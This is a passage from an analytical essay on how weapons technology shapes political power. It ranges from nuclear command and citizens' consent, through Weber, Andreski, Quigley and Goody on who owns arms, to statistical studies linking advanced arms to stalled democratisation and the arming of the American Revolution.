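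Much here depends on the assumption of independence. One missile aimed at the capital could kill all three people, a single false radar warning could mislead all of them, and two people need time to confer. These are real reasons for a government to prefer another arrangement, but they depend on where its leaders are, how good its warning systems are and how quickly it intends to respond, none of which is determined by the bomb's lethality.

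Feaver gives another reason to doubt that rigid command is always safest. In his view, the rules about who holds the codes matter more than the locks, and the reliability of the people matters more than either. When senior leaders impose very restrictive controls, officers who fear the controls will keep them from doing their jobs look for ways around them, and the leaders may not find out. Rigid rules can therefore make the system less predictable. Feaver also told the senators that engineers could have removed people from the launch sequence decades ago, but that every generation of leaders had thought this extremely foolhardy. They wanted someone in the chain who could notice that an order made no sense.

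People still disagree about how much judgement that person should use. The Ferret's *Trident commanders ‘not legally responsible’ for nuclear attack* describes an argument between two former British submarine commanders. Rear Admiral John Gower denied that captains would be in legal jeopardy if they launched a first strike. Robert Forsyth replied that a captain who obeyed without question could be guilty of a war crime.

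### Scarry, Deudney and the power of citizens

Elaine Scarry, a literary scholar at Harvard, thinks that nuclear weapons not only impose strict discipline on the people who handle them but also take away citizens' power to refuse a war. As van Buuren explains, a conventional war needs soldiers at the front and workers in the factories, so people can withdraw their consent even after it has begun, by dodging the draft, deserting or disrupting production. A nuclear war needs very few people and may be over in minutes, so it would make no difference if millions refused to take part. Scarry calls the result a "thermonuclear monarchy" and argues that the American Constitution cannot justify it.

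The best objection is that citizens consent in advance. They elect the president, and their representatives approve the money for the arsenal, which is how democracies authorise most of what governments do. Van Buuren replies that agreeing to keep a weapon isn't the same as agreeing to a particular use of it. Voters also learn little from elections about how a candidate would act, because a leader who would never fire has to sound like one who would, or the threat will stop working. Someone who votes for deterrence alone may therefore elect a president who is willing to launch, in which case their consent covers much less than the objection requires.

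The political theorist Daniel Deudney studies republican government, in which no single person holds unchecked power. He argues that democracies come under more pressure to give up some of their checks as outside threats grow, and that missiles that arrive within minutes are an extreme threat. If a country must decide whether to retaliate before they land, a legislature has no time to debate, and only one person can decide quickly enough. Deudney calls this condition "nuclear despotism".

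Speed matters only for retaliation, however, because a country considering a first strike has no missiles on their way to it. Van Buuren cites an American estimate from 1985 that the US government would have two or three days to decide on a nuclear first strike if the Soviet Union attacked Europe, enough time to consult at least a few legislators. Even retaliation can wait if the weapons survive, as those on submarines probably would. On this basis, India plans to respond after a delay.

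Deudney's side has a good answer to the last point. The submarines may survive after every elected leader who could give them an order is dead, leaving an officer to decide. A democracy that wants an elected leader to decide therefore has to let that leader act fast and almost alone. Van Buuren concludes that one-person control follows from a strategy of quick and certain retaliation, which governments could change, though at some risk. The American president's power to strike first without consulting anyone is harder to defend this way, since a first strike doesn't have to be decided in the few minutes before a missile lands.

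Secrecy is the clearest evidence for the spillover that Winner feared. The United States declared all information on nuclear science "born secret", including anything from unclassified sources that was relevant to building a bomb. Van Buuren describes how this secrecy spread to policy areas well beyond nuclear weapons, and notes that American nuclear documents take an average of 57 years to be declassified. Voters can't hold a president to account for decisions they learn about half a century later. But the spread has had limits, since the nuclear democracies have not formally restricted free speech to protect deterrence.

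### A bomb as cheap as a bicycle

Orwell's imagined atomic bomb, as cheap as a bicycle or an alarm clock, is a useful test of how command depends on production. If the bomb were as lethal as before and only its cost had changed, it would still need strict control, because one wrongful use would be a catastrophe. If each of a country's 30 million households had a bomb, and only one household in a million misused it each year, there would be 30 explosions a year.

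But the government would have lost its means of control. It can put electronic locks on weapons that it builds, but a bomb made in a shed would have no lock. The president's sole authority binds the officers who look after the government's weapons, but it would not bind a private citizen who owned a bomb.

This suggests that nuclear command is partly an effect of scarce production. The Thor missiles that the United States stationed in Britain under an agreement of February 1958 illustrate this. *Britain's Nuclear Command, Control and Operations* records that British airmen manned all the Thor squadrons, but American officers kept control of the warheads. The United States could insist on this because it owned the warheads and could withhold them. If the airmen could have easily bought warheads elsewhere, American custody would not have restrained them.

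Yet scarcity cannot fully explain command. Armies use training, pay and punishment to command soldiers who carry cheap rifles, and a general could command soldiers with cheap atomic bombs in the same way. But an army can survive a few disobedient riflemen, whereas a few disobedient soldiers with atomic bombs could each destroy a city. Military discipline also would not control civilians who had such bombs. To regain control, a government that survived long enough would have to search homes and watch the whole population, extending to everyone the strict authority that Winner placed inside the nuclear organisation.

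A defender of the argument from command can accept all this and reply that scarcity makes central command possible but does not determine its form. Few countries can afford a very large telescope, but committees of astronomers can share out the observing time because nobody dies if they choose badly. The bomb is under strict command because it is so lethal. It was also scarce throughout the period when Eisenhower gave his commanders advance authority to use it, his successors added locks and Britain chose to rely on its captains. The cost of making the bomb therefore cannot explain these differences, which came from judgements about surprise attack and how far to trust officers.

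The reply shows that command is a separate influence on a technology's politics, but it also weakens Winner's claim. He wrote that the bomb is so lethal that it must be kept under a strict chain of command for as long as it exists. Such control might be needed for that long, but governments can maintain it only while bombs remain hard to make.

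## The argument from ownership and skill: Weber, Andreski, Quigley and Goody

A medieval knight, like a modern conscript, relied on other people to make his weapons. But the knight owned his sword, horse and armour, and had spent years learning to use them. If he fell out with his king, he could ride home with everything he needed to go on fighting. A conscript hands in his rifle when he leaves the army. Some writers think that who holds weapons and knows how to use them matters more to politics than how hard the weapons are to make.

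### Weber on soldiers who equip themselves

In *Politics as a Vocation*, a 1919 lecture, the German sociologist Max Weber sorted all states by who owns the things needed to rule, such as weapons, horses, money and buildings. In some states the officials and fighters own these things, while in others the ruler owns them and the officials and fighters only use them, as factory workers use machines they do not own.

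The comparison with industry shows why it doesn't matter here how the equipment is made. A weaver who owns his loom, even if a carpenter built it, can stop working for one merchant and sell his cloth to another, while a mill worker who leaves the mill also leaves the loom. Similarly, a vassal who brings his own horse and armour to war has much more to bargain with than a soldier who draws his equipment from the lord's stores. In the same lecture Weber said that organised rule depends on the obedience of a staff and on control of the material goods needed for violence. A ruler who supplies the weapons controls those goods, and his soldiers' dependence on him helps keep them obedient.

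Self-equipment does not always spread power widely, though. In his posthumous *General Economic History*, Weber described how better weapons and longer training created a professional military class. Poorer men could not afford the equipment and had no time to train. Men with property went on equipping themselves and kept the full status of free men. Owning their arms protected them from the ruler, and they grew richer from booty, while the rest stayed on their farms and owed more and more services and taxes.

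Power over an army can also change hands while its weapons stay the same. Weber's example is the Caliphate from the tenth century, when Turkish soldiers dominated it. A ruler who could not pay his soldiers let them collect taxes for themselves, and they became a military nobility whose income the central government no longer controlled. But Weber also concluded that military organisation alone had not determined how far slavery or capitalism developed in ancient states, because the economies of states with feudal levies, mercenaries or professional armies varied so much. Heller reproduces this passage in *Weber, Sociology of Ancient Civilisations*.

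The argument that later writers built on this distinction has three premises:

1. People who hold arms and can use them are harder to coerce than people who cannot.
2. How many people are in this position depends on what arms cost the user, how long they take to master and who controls the supply, whoever makes them.
3. Rulers have to share wealth or power with armed people whom they cannot easily coerce or replace.

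If all three are true, a society where many people hold arms and can use them will tend to be more equal than one where few do.

### Andreski's ratio

The sociologist Stanislav Andreski tried to make this measurable in *Military Organization and Society* (1954). Liberty and Power's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005) quotes his central claim, that military organisation shapes society mainly by determining the distribution of "naked power", meaning the ability to use violence. He treated economic power as derived from naked power, because a rich man keeps his wealth only as long as nobody takes it by force.

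Andreski's main measure was the *military participation ratio*, the share of the population that bears arms. If 100 people in a community of 1,000 serve as warriors, the ratio is 10 per cent. *The economics of social stratification in premodern societies* (Rowthorn, Guzmán and Rodríguez-Sickert, 2011) instead divides warriors by peasants, which gives 11 per cent if everyone else is a peasant. Andreski expected inequality to fall as the ratio rose. A ruler who needs most of the men to fight has to keep them willing, and cannot easily use force on them if they refuse. If only a few are needed, the ruler can pay them well out of what everyone else produces.

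He also expected inequality to rise with what he called the *facility of suppression*, meaning how easily those who control the armed forces can put down the rest of the population. Castles, armour and fast communications make suppression easier. By 1954 he thought that better transport and the growing superiority of organised forces over unarmed people had made it fairly easy to hold down the whole world. He doubted that even the United States would keep its liberal traditions if it did so.

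Simple arithmetic, which is not Andreski's, shows how the two ideas work together. Suppose the armed part of a population stays loyal to the ruler. If it makes up 1 per cent of the people, each armed person has to hold down 99 others. At 10 per cent the number falls to nine, and at 50 per cent to one. A new weapon that lets one soldier control ten times as many people therefore lets a ruler manage with far fewer soldiers and share the proceeds with fewer people. Easier suppression may thus lower the ratio, so a historian cannot treat the two as separate causes.

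The kingdom of Ankole, in what is now Uganda, fits the theory well. Rowthorn and colleagues, drawing on Andreski, write that the cattle-keeping Hima conquered the farming Iru some time before British rule, made them pay tribute and denied them political rights. Only Hima men could bear arms. (Rowthorn and colleagues write that only Iru men could, but this must be a slip, since the Iru were the conquered people.) So the few people who bore arms took a share of what the others produced.

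Judging by their own model, the ratio may be more a symptom of inequality than a cause of it. The model describes a premodern society with two hereditary classes, warriors and food producers, whose numbers grow or shrink until each class has just enough children to replace itself. Warriors' children cost more to raise because they need weapons and training. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a peasant family needs 10 measures of grain a year to replace itself and a warrior family needs 30. Warriors will end up three times as rich as peasants. If weapons become more expensive and a warrior family needs 40, warriors will end up four times as rich and the ratio of warriors to peasants will fall, as Andreski would expect.

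Suppose instead that weapons stay the same and the peasants win a larger share of the harvest. They raise more children until each family is back to 10 measures, while the number of warriors falls until each remaining warrior family again has 30. The ratio of warriors to peasants has changed, but the gap in income between them is the same. In this model, the cost of equipping and training a fighter decides inequality. The model assumes that peasants never fight, so we can't use it to work out what would happen if they armed themselves.

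The Soviet Union in the Second World War does not fit the theory, at least if we look only at the ratio. More than 30 million people served, roughly one in six of the population, and many came home with years of experience using weapons. Stalin gave them no share in power. Most collective farmers could not get the internal passports they needed to move freely until the 1970s.

The Soviet case would not have surprised Andreski. According to Liberty and Power, he expected modern states to combine mass mobilisation with strict subordination, and he thought this would increase inequality. He could also have cited the secret police and the tanks as evidence that suppression was easy. But a high ratio and easy suppression have opposite effects, so without an independent measure of suppression, a defender of his theory can always decide afterwards that suppression was strong enough to outweigh the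 ratio. The case shows the limits of counting armed people. The soldiers carried rifles and knew how to shoot, but the state owned the rifles and took them back, so by Weber's standard they were closer to mill workers than to knights.

### Quigley's amateur weapons

The American historian Carroll Quigley explained more exactly when ordinary people can arm themselves. In *Introduction to Weapons Systems and Political Stability* (1983), he defined *amateur* weapons as cheap to obtain and easy to use, and *specialist* weapons as expensive and difficult to use. A weapon is cheap if an ordinary man can buy it with no more than a year's savings, and easy to use if he can become skilled with it after weeks or months of training.

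Neither test is about how a weapon is made. Quigley called the period around 1880 the golden age of amateur weapons, because the best ones available were probably the Winchester rifle and the Colt revolver. Both came from large American factories full of machine tools, and no village smith could have matched them for price and quality. But Quigley put their cost at not much more than 100 dollars, which most American men could raise within a year, and thought anyone could learn to use them in days or weeks. No government had anything better, and Quigley argued that when most men can have the best weapons, a minority cannot easily force a majority to obey, so political equality and majority rule become more likely.

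His examples of specialist weapons are the knight and the castle of about 1100. Fewer than one man in a hundred could afford them, and they took years of training to use well. Jet planes and armoured vehicles are specialist weapons too. So is the workshop-made weapon in the earlier example, which any town could make but no household could afford.

Orwell thought the musket was democratic because people could make it almost anywhere, but Quigley held that guns were expensive and hard to use for more than four hundred years after 1350. In his view, only mass production and a cheap, convenient handgun changed this in the nineteenth century. Craftsmen in small workshops had made most of the early guns, which mainly armed the professional soldiers of kings.

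Whether people can afford a weapon depends on their income as well as its price. Quigley thought democracy failed to take hold in southern and eastern Europe partly because living standards there rose so slowly that armies had moved on to machine guns and rapid-firing artillery before ordinary people could afford guns. He explained the citizen-soldiers of ancient Greece in a similar way. By 600 BC iron was becoming cheaper and the Greeks were becoming richer, so a substantial part of the male population could buy a heavy infantryman's equipment.

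On his account, widely held weapons mainly give people the power to refuse. He defined superior defensive weapons by the ability to say "No" to an order and enforce the refusal. He also pointed out that a gun can kill a prisoner but cannot make him get into a vehicle if he refuses, whereas a policeman's baton can apply just enough force. Villagers with rifles may be able to keep the tax collector out but still be unable to govern anyone else.

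Events in Mississippi in 1875, the year Quigley chose as the high point of amateur weapons, count against his claim that equal access to the best weapons protects majorities. The state had a black majority, but armed white groups used threats and killings to keep Republican voters away from the polls, and their party took over the state. Cheap rifles and revolvers helped a minority to rule because it was better organised and faced little resistance from the federal government. Quigley did list organisation and morale among the elements of force, along with weapons, but his claim holds only if the majority is at least as well organised as its opponents.

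### Fitting regimes to weapons

Quigley's theory is best known from a short table in the foreword to his book, by Harry Hogan, which the blog Isegoria reprints. In slightly different words, it runs as follows:

| Period | Main military force | Form of government |
|---|---|---|
| 970 to 1200 | Armoured knights and their castles | Feudal lordship |
| 1200 to 1520 | Hired men-at-arms and archers | Kings ruling through feudal ties |
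| 1520 to 1800 | Hired troops with muskets, pikes and cannon | Kings from ruling dynasties |
| 1800 to 1935 | Very large armies of citizens | Democracy |
| From 1935 | Specialist soldiers | Rule by managers and officials |

States that do not match their row are easy to find. The Dutch Republic fought with muskets, pikes and artillery for two centuries without a king. Germany and Russia had enormous conscript armies in 1914, but neither was a democracy. One reader of Isegoria noted that democratic Greeks and imperial Persians fought each other with broadly similar weapons, and that armies had specialists long before 1935. Another asked how anyone could tell whether a weapon favours attack or defence before seeing who wins, since drones seem to do both.

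A more general worry is that an author who already knows how politics turned out can choose the weapon and the dates to match. Quigley's table runs from the Stone Age to the twentieth century and dates weapons and politics separately, so it is easier to see how much room he had. Political change follows the change in weapons by 500 years at the end of the Stone Age, 100 years in early classical Greece, 50 years after 1780 and 17 years after 1917. Quigley reasonably expected these delays to shrink as news travelled faster, but he had no rule for predicting them. If delays can be any length, almost any change of regime will follow some change of weapons.

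In Quigley's defence, his definition of an amateur weapon does not depend on politics. We can look up the price of a Colt, the wages of a labourer and the time it took to train a recruit without knowing who won an election. It is less certain which weapon was the best or most important, and over what area.

In his table, Quigley also dated the age of specialist weapons from 1917 and the authoritarian age it produced from 1934, with no end date for either. That was a forecast events could test. He died in 1977, before most of the democracies of the late twentieth century existed. Weapons kept becoming more specialised while democracy spread, so his forecast failed for much the same reason as Orwell's.

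### Goody on the bow, the horse and the gun

The British anthropologist Jack Goody compared societies that used different weapons in the same region at about the same time. In *Technology, Tradition, and the State in Africa* (1971), he argued that historians of Africa had paid too much attention to who owned the land and too little to who owned what he called the means of destruction. Land in much of West Africa was plentiful and people could move elsewhere, so controlling land gave a ruler less power over them than controlling weapons did.

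Almost any man could make a bow from local materials, and Goody associated the bow with peoples who had no kings or chiefs with much authority. The production and ownership arguments lead to the same conclusion here, because people who can make a weapon for themselves also own it.

Horses were much more expensive. Disease carried by the tsetse fly killed them in the forest and made them hard to breed in much of the country to its north, so buyers often had to bring them from further away. They also needed fodder, care and skilled riders. In the savannah kingdoms, mounted nobles ruled farmers who fought on foot or did not fight at all. The horse is an odd case for Orwell's rule, since horses are not manufactured. Their price and upkeep limited ownership to a few people.

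The gun is Goody's most useful example. European workshops made most of the guns that reached West Africa by sea, and local smiths found them easier to repair than to make. A ruler near the coast could therefore control the supply of guns he couldn't make if he controlled the routes by which they arrived. The kings of Asante, in what is now Ghana, tried to keep guns from passing through their territory to the peoples further north. Control of the road from the coast did much more to decide who held power in Asante than the cost of a gun workshop in Birmingham.

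Weber had already described how such control could strengthen a ruler. In *General Economic History* he wrote that chiefs at first regulated trade with outsiders on behalf of the tribe, then charged foreign merchants for protection, and finally traded for themselves and shut everyone else out. They could lend their profits to their own people, force debtors into bondage and accumulate land. His examples included the coast of Cameroon and the Pharaohs. If the goods include guns, the chief also gains the means to enforce his monopoly.

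Later historians have kept much of Goody's picture, including the high cost of horses and the advantage of states close to the coast, but have been more doubtful about how tightly rulers controlled guns. In *Royal Monopoly and Private Enterprise in the Atlantic Trade* (1977), Robin Law argued that the kings of Dahomey had important privileges in overseas trade but never a complete monopoly, because private merchants traded alongside them.

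The number of guns imported is another reason for doubt. In *The Import of Firearms into West Africa 1750–1807* (1977), Joseph Inikori estimated that between 283,000 and 394,000 arrived every year. A large share went to Bonny, in the Niger Delta. Many Igbo communities inland from Bonny had no king, so a region could take in many guns without developing a central state. In nineteenth-century Ibadan, a Yoruba city in what is now Nigeria, war chiefs bought guns from the coast and armed their own followers, and power stayed divided among the chiefs.

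These cases count against a simple rule that imported guns make strong kings. They fit a more limited version of Goody's argument, in which the number of routes and buyers matters. A ruler who controls the only road can decide who gets guns, whereas several chiefs who can each deal with the coast arm themselves and limit one another's power. Trade figures alone cannot establish whether guns made a king strong, because he had to be fairly strong already to police a road.

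### Where the makers still matter

The ownership argument can explain several things that the cost of production cannot. It explains why workshop guns mainly served professional armies for centuries while factory revolvers ended up in farmhouses, and how Asante's kings gained power from weapons that other people made. It also distinguishes a vassal from a conscript even if the same smith made their swords. But the price Quigley's buyer pays still depends on how the weapon is made. The Colt was cheap because a factory made it in large numbers.

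Quigley also accepted that production matters to power between states. Almost any group could make stone weapons, fewer could make iron ones, and very few could make nuclear ones. He thought this concentration of production, together with better transport and communications, had let advanced states extend their rule over larger and larger areas. On his account, production affects how large states become, while price and training affect how they treat their own people.

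A bigger gap in his theory is that his two tests cover buying a weapon and learning to use it, but not keeping it supplied with ammunition. In 1880 the owner of a Winchester could cast his own bullets and refill spent brass cases at home, but he still needed factory-made primers, the small caps that set off the powder. This hardly mattered as long as shops sold them freely. But a government that controlled the factories or the railways could have cut off his supply, like the state that withheld cartridges in the earlier example. Practising enough to become a good shot would also have used up some of the primers he had stored.

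Rulers who relied on imported guns were in the same position on a larger scale. In the Brussels Act of 1890, the European powers and several other states agreed to restrict the arms trade across most of tropical Africa. They banned general sales of modern rifles but allowed sales of flintlocks under certain conditions. African rulers who had benefited from controlling the trade now faced suppliers acting together, though smuggling continued. Samori Touré ruled a large state in the West African interior. His smiths could copy French repeating rifles by hand, but they could not make enough to equip his army, and the French captured him in 1898.

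## What the statistics on arms and democracy show

Orwell and Quigley could each pick the weapon that defined an age after seeing how its politics had turned out. A fairer test would be to start from a fixed list of weapons, find out when each country acquired them, and see which countries became democracies. The political scientist Jacob Gerner Hariri and the economist Asger Mose Wingender tried to do this in *Jumping the Gun* (2023), which followed 29 weapons technologies in all independent countries from 1820 to 2010. They concluded that modern arms spread faster than economic development, and that this held back democracy by helping autocrats suppress popular resistance.

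### How the index works

Hariri and Wingender (2025) explain the method in detail in *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023*. They built this larger data set for Correlates of War, a long-running academic collection of conflict statistics. It also has 29 technologies, but the list differs slightly because it includes armed drones. The other groups are small arms, machine guns, artillery, tanks, fighter aircraft and combat helicopters. Hariri and Wingender left out nuclear weapons and warships, as well as ballistic missiles, which governments rarely use at home. They asked military historians which inventions had clearly improved on earlier weapons in range, reliability or rate of fire. They then searched about 500 sources, including old intelligence reports and the sales registers of arms makers such as Krupp and Colt, for the year each state's army or police first used each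 invention.

A country's score in a given year is the number of technologies it has reached:

*I*(*i*, *t*) = sum over all technologies *j* of *d*(*i*, *j*, *t*)

Here *d* is 1 if country *i* uses technology *j* in year *t*, or uses something more advanced in the same group, and 0 otherwise. For example, a country with box-magazine rifles gets six points for small arms, because that rifle is sixth on the list, after the flintlock musket and four other types. If it also has hand-cranked machine guns (one point) and rifled artillery (two points), it scores nine. Buying early jet fighters would add three points, because the country also gets credit for the two older generations of aircraft.

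Every step in the index counts the same, so a better musket adds as much to a country's score as a stealth fighter. Hariri and Wingender argue that most countries adopt weapons in roughly the order they were invented, so the index should usually rank countries correctly even though the gaps between scores mean little. The index also leaves out how many weapons a country has. Hariri and Wingender defend this by arguing that armies re-equip quickly once they start, as Russia did when it adopted a new magazine rifle in 1891 and made two million within five years.

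### The size of the effect

Hariri and Wingender report in *The Perils of Modern Arms* that, at a given income per person, autocracies with more advanced arms than the median autocracy were half as likely to become democracies as those with less advanced arms. Ignoring income would hide some of this difference, because rich countries tend to have better weapons and are also more likely to become democratic.

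The half-as-likely figure is a correlation. The University of Copenhagen's *Modern arms technologies help autocratic rulers stay in power* estimates that the weapons themselves make the best-armed autocracies about 1.3 percentage points less likely to become democracies each year than the worst-armed. This is a large effect because democratisation is rare. If a poorly armed autocracy has a 2 per cent chance of becoming a democracy each year and a well-armed one has a 0.7 per cent chance, their chances of doing so at least once are 18 and 7 per cent over ten years, and 45 and 19 per cent over thirty.

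Scientia's *Democratisation Becomes Less Likely When Arms Technology Surpasses Economic Development*, a popular account of the research, gives the ten-year difference as 14 percentage points, which seems too high. If the yearly chances are constant, a gap of 1.3 points produces a difference of at most about 12 points over ten years. Compounding 1.3 per cent like interest gives 14, but that is the wrong calculation for an event that either happens or doesn't.

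Protests seem to account for much of the effect. Popular uprisings contributed to about two in three democratisations between 1820 and 2010, according to the University of Copenhagen. In the newer data, a resistance movement had raised the chance of democratisation by 15 percentage points one year after it began, but only in autocracies with less advanced arms. In better-armed autocracies, Hariri and Wingender found a small effect in the first year, which could be due to chance, and almost none after that.

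Advanced arms also protected rulers against every other kind of regime change except military coups. This exception makes sense if the outcome depends on who has the weapons at hand. A ruler with tanks is safer from a crowd, but the officers who command the tanks can still remove him. Hariri and Wingender suggest that new weapons make officers more able to seize power but less inclined to. They quote the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who recommended keeping soldiers happy with new equipment.

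These results are compatible with the spread of democracy after 1945, when weapons were becoming more destructive everywhere. Hariri and Wingender divide autocracies into better-armed and worse-armed halves each year, so they compare countries within the same year. The same jets might put an autocracy in the upper half in 1960 and in the lower half in 2000. The comparison therefore can't show whether an age of tanks is less democratic than an age of muskets, although Hariri and Wingender quote Orwell's rule about ages to support their conclusion.

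### Whether the weapons caused it

A ruler who is already secure may have more money and time to buy weapons, so well-armed countries could be less likely to democratise even if the arms had no effect. Hariri and Wingender therefore used an *instrument*, something that changes how well armed a country is but should not affect its chances of democratising in any other way.

Their instrument is other countries' adoption of arms, weighted by the inverse of distance, so a country 500 kilometres away counts ten times as much as one 5,000 kilometres away. If new weapons reach one autocracy's neighbours years before they reach another's, the first autocracy will probably acquire them sooner, for reasons its ruler did not choose. The researchers then look only at the part of each country's armament that its neighbours' adoption predicts, and find that it goes with fewer transitions to democracy.

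But neighbours' weapons could affect a country's politics directly. In their later analysis, Hariri and Wingender found that countries adopted a weapon about three years sooner if a neighbour had acquired it within ten years of its introduction, and they attribute this to fear of attack. A country that fears attack may give its leader emergency powers whether or not it buys tanks. Near the Soviet Union, Soviet troops as well as Soviet weapons kept some rulers in office. This second problem is probably less serious, because most of the gap between better-armed and worse-armed autocracies arose before the Second World War and after 1989.

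Hariri and Wingender found no sign that their instrument was related to income, trade, wars or lesser military disputes, any of which could have influenced democracy in another way. Three outside researchers, Sen, Maitra and Cameron (2023), later tested this and other parts of the study in *A Comment on Jumping The Gun*. They first reproduced the main results from the original data and code, then changed the analysis in three ways.

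They first replaced the equal weights with weights that fell with a technology's age, so that in 2000 a weapon adopted in 1999 had a weight of 1 and one adopted in 1900 had a weight of 1/100. The estimated effects were about the same size, although some were less statistically significant and the instrument predicted armament somewhat less strongly. They then left out one country, decade or region at a time to see whether a few unusual cases had produced the result. No single country had, and the estimates changed little when they left out decades or regions.

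The test of the instrument was less reassuring. Sen and colleagues shuffled its values at random 1,000 times and counted how often the shuffled version was as closely related to each outcome as the real one. This happened once for income, 21 times for wars, and never for trade or military disputes. On this test, the instrument seems related to all four outcomes, which makes it less certain that neighbours' weapons affect democracy only through a country's own weapons. Sen and colleagues concluded only that this part of the original argument had become less clear.

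The test deserves limited weight because, to save computing time, it shuffled the finished instrument rather than rebuilding it from shuffled data. This destroys the instrument's geographical pattern, in which neighbouring countries have similar values, and can make an ordinary regional similarity look like a real relationship. The main estimates control for income but may not fully account for war, which can bring down a dictator or give him an excuse to stay. The link between advanced arms and less democratisation looks solid, and the evidence that the arms are the cause is good but not settled.

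### When arms arrive before prosperity

In their second paper, in the *Journal of Politics*, Hariri and Wingender examine why western Europe became democratic when much of the rest of the world did not. They call it *coercive imbalance* when a country's weapons are much more advanced than its economy and society. According to Scientia, for example, the poorest countries in 2010 had lower incomes per person than the richest countries did in 1820, but on average they had adopted as many weapons technologies as the rich countries had in the 1960s.

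In western Europe, weapons and civilian industry developed together. Krupp made steel, Armstrong made hydraulic machinery, and Henry Bessemer developed his cheap way of making steel because he wanted stronger guns. The industrial growth that gave rulers better weapons also produced subjects with the money and confidence to demand political rights. *Arms and the Disadvantage of Technological Backwardness*, on The Journal of Politics blog, explains that rulers elsewhere could buy the weapons from abroad without needing factories, engineers or a large middle class.

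The two researchers found that from 1850 to 2010, coercive imbalances led to less democracy, more violent repression and more corrupt bureaucracies. Hariri's summary in *Arms Technology and the Coercive Imbalance Outside Western Europe* (2023) lists three methods: ordinary regression, a method that accounts for each country's past, and an instrumental variable. The instrument again relies on the geographical spread of weapons, so it does not resolve the doubts about the first paper's instrument.

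In this account, production plays almost the opposite role from the one it plays in Orwell's argument. A country that could make modern weapons usually had an industrial economy, which also strengthened its citizens. If so, a ruler who imports weapons may gain more power over his people than one whose country makes them.

Orwell thought expensive weapons helped despots because ordinary people could not get them. Hariri and Wingender agree that tanks and aircraft cost far more apiece than muskets, but they stress how much destruction a government gets for its money. By Scientia's figures, a modern assault rifle costs the American government only 2.5 times as much as a flintlock did in the early nineteenth century. A tank can be good value for a government and still too expensive for a household, so both explanations may be right about it. But many households can also afford an assault rifle,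 and a government gets a point on the index for having it, regardless of who else does.

Modern weapons may also have reduced the need for soldiers. Hariri and Wingender found that, at the same level of military spending, states with better weapons had fewer soldiers. If rulers once gave men the vote partly because they needed them to fight, as Andreski's theory suggests, a smaller army gives them less reason to do so. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014) use data on thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000 and attribute both the rise and the decline of mass armies to technology. They argue that railways, a largely civilian technology, let governments move and feed huge armies in the nineteenth century, and that weapons able to strike precisely from a distance made such armies less useful in the late twentieth. On this account, railways did much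 to determine how many men a state could field, regardless of who made their rifles.

Copper sheathing, a dual-use technology that protects wooden hulls from shipworm and weed, also spread faster in military use. Hariri and Wingender note that Britain's Navy Board first ordered it for large warships in 1779, and that the whole Royal Navy had it by 1786. Only 3 per cent of the merchant ships registered with Lloyd's of London had it that year, and only 18 per cent had it by 1816.

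The navy and the merchant fleet could buy copper in the same country, so who could make it does not explain why one adopted it sooner. Hariri and Wingender attribute the difference to organisation, since one board could order copper for every warship while each merchant shipowner decided for himself. Shipowners also needed to expect the copper to pay for itself, whereas the navy might want faster ships at almost any price. A government can therefore equip all its forces with a dual-use technology decades before most private owners have it, even when everyone is free to buy it.

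### Buyers and makers of weapons

The index records which weapons a state uses, whether it made or imported them. The production argument would be weaker if rulers who imported their weapons gained as much as rulers whose countries made them. Hariri and Wingender's instrument offers some evidence that they did, because it measures the effect of weapons that spread from one country to another. But a country can respond to a neighbour's new rifle by making its own, as Russia did in 1891, so weapons that spread were not always imported.

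In their replication, Sen and colleagues also found no statistically detectable difference between members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and non-members. This is only a hint about makers and buyers, because OECD membership is a rough stand-in for making weapons. Denmark is a member but buys most of its major weapons, while China is a non-member that makes its own. The estimates for non-members were also often imprecise.

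Neither the replication nor Hariri and Wingender's accounts of their two papers gives separate results for importers and producers. A direct test would split each autocracy's score in two:

chance of democratisation = *a* − *b*₁ × (technologies made at home) − *b*₂ × (technologies imported) + other causes

If *b*₁ and *b*₂ were equal, the source of a ruler's weapons would make no difference to his survival. If *b*₁ were larger, home production would have an added benefit for him, such as protection from embargoes. If the coercive imbalance account is right, *b*₂ might be larger, unless the "other causes" already include industrial development.

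Some of the data for such a test exist. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, has records of major arms transfers since 1950, and *The Interwar Period International Trade in Arms* (Mehrl and Thurner, 2025) covers 1920 to 1939, including small arms and ammunition. A harder problem is that few autocracies have ever made a full range of modern weapons, so the estimate for home production would depend heavily on a handful of cases such as imperial Germany, the Soviet Union and China.

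The data on wars come closer to separating the effect of making weapons from the effect of having them. In 103 wars between states from 1816 to 2007, attackers won 89 per cent of the time when their arms were more advanced than their target's, and 50 per cent when they were less advanced. Hariri and Wingender then accounted for which side had greater material resources, measured by steel production, energy use, population and military spending. Better arms were still associated with a 29 percentage point higher chance of winning, and greater resources with a 24 point higher chance. Engels was right that industry matters in war, but using better weapons seems to help even when the other side has the stronger economy.

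These figures do not measure a supplier's power after the sale. Hariri and Wingender do not lower a country's score when it loses a technology, so a country whose jets cannot fly for lack of spare parts keeps the same score. *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023* (2026) describes a newer version of the data with 31 technologies, now including ballistic missiles, but it also tracks adoption by states.

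The index also leaves out privately owned guns. A government with assault rifles gets the same score whether its people have none or have one in every house, so the index cannot be used to test the ownership argument that an armed population is harder to coerce. Testing it would require yearly estimates of private gun ownership in autocracies, which are very scarce for most of the past two centuries.

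## Factory-made weapons that spread widely: the musket, the rifle and the AK-47

There may be too few estimates of private gun ownership for statistical analysis, but historians and investigators have traced several weapons from the factory to their users. The American Revolution is the most direct test of Orwell's argument, because he credited its success partly to a musket that people could make almost anywhere.

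### How the American rebels armed themselves

The colonies had gunsmiths who made muskets, but not many. The historian Robert Smith estimates that about 350 craftsmen in all thirteen colonies could make a firearm, according to the Journal of the American Revolution's *Book review* (2016) of his *Manufacturing Independence*. When Pennsylvania placed a large order in 1775, it got 363 muskets. Even if each craftsman had finished a musket every week, an invented and probably generous rate, the 350 would have needed more than three years to make 60,000. That many French arms arrived in 1777 alone, and more than 100,000 came during the whole war, according to the Museum of the American Revolution.

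The rebels also had guns from before the war. *A Most Intricate Department* (Barna, 1984) reports that colonies such as Massachusetts and Pennsylvania had gathered over 42,000 muskets by early 1776. The rebel governments took guns from loyalists, from the Crown and even from their own supporters, but they could expect this to work only once. Congress imported just 2,000 muskets in 1776, and most of the 12,000 that the French ship *Amphitrite* delivered the next year were unfit for service. The Journal of the American Revolution suggests that they were trade guns, meant for Native American or African buyers.

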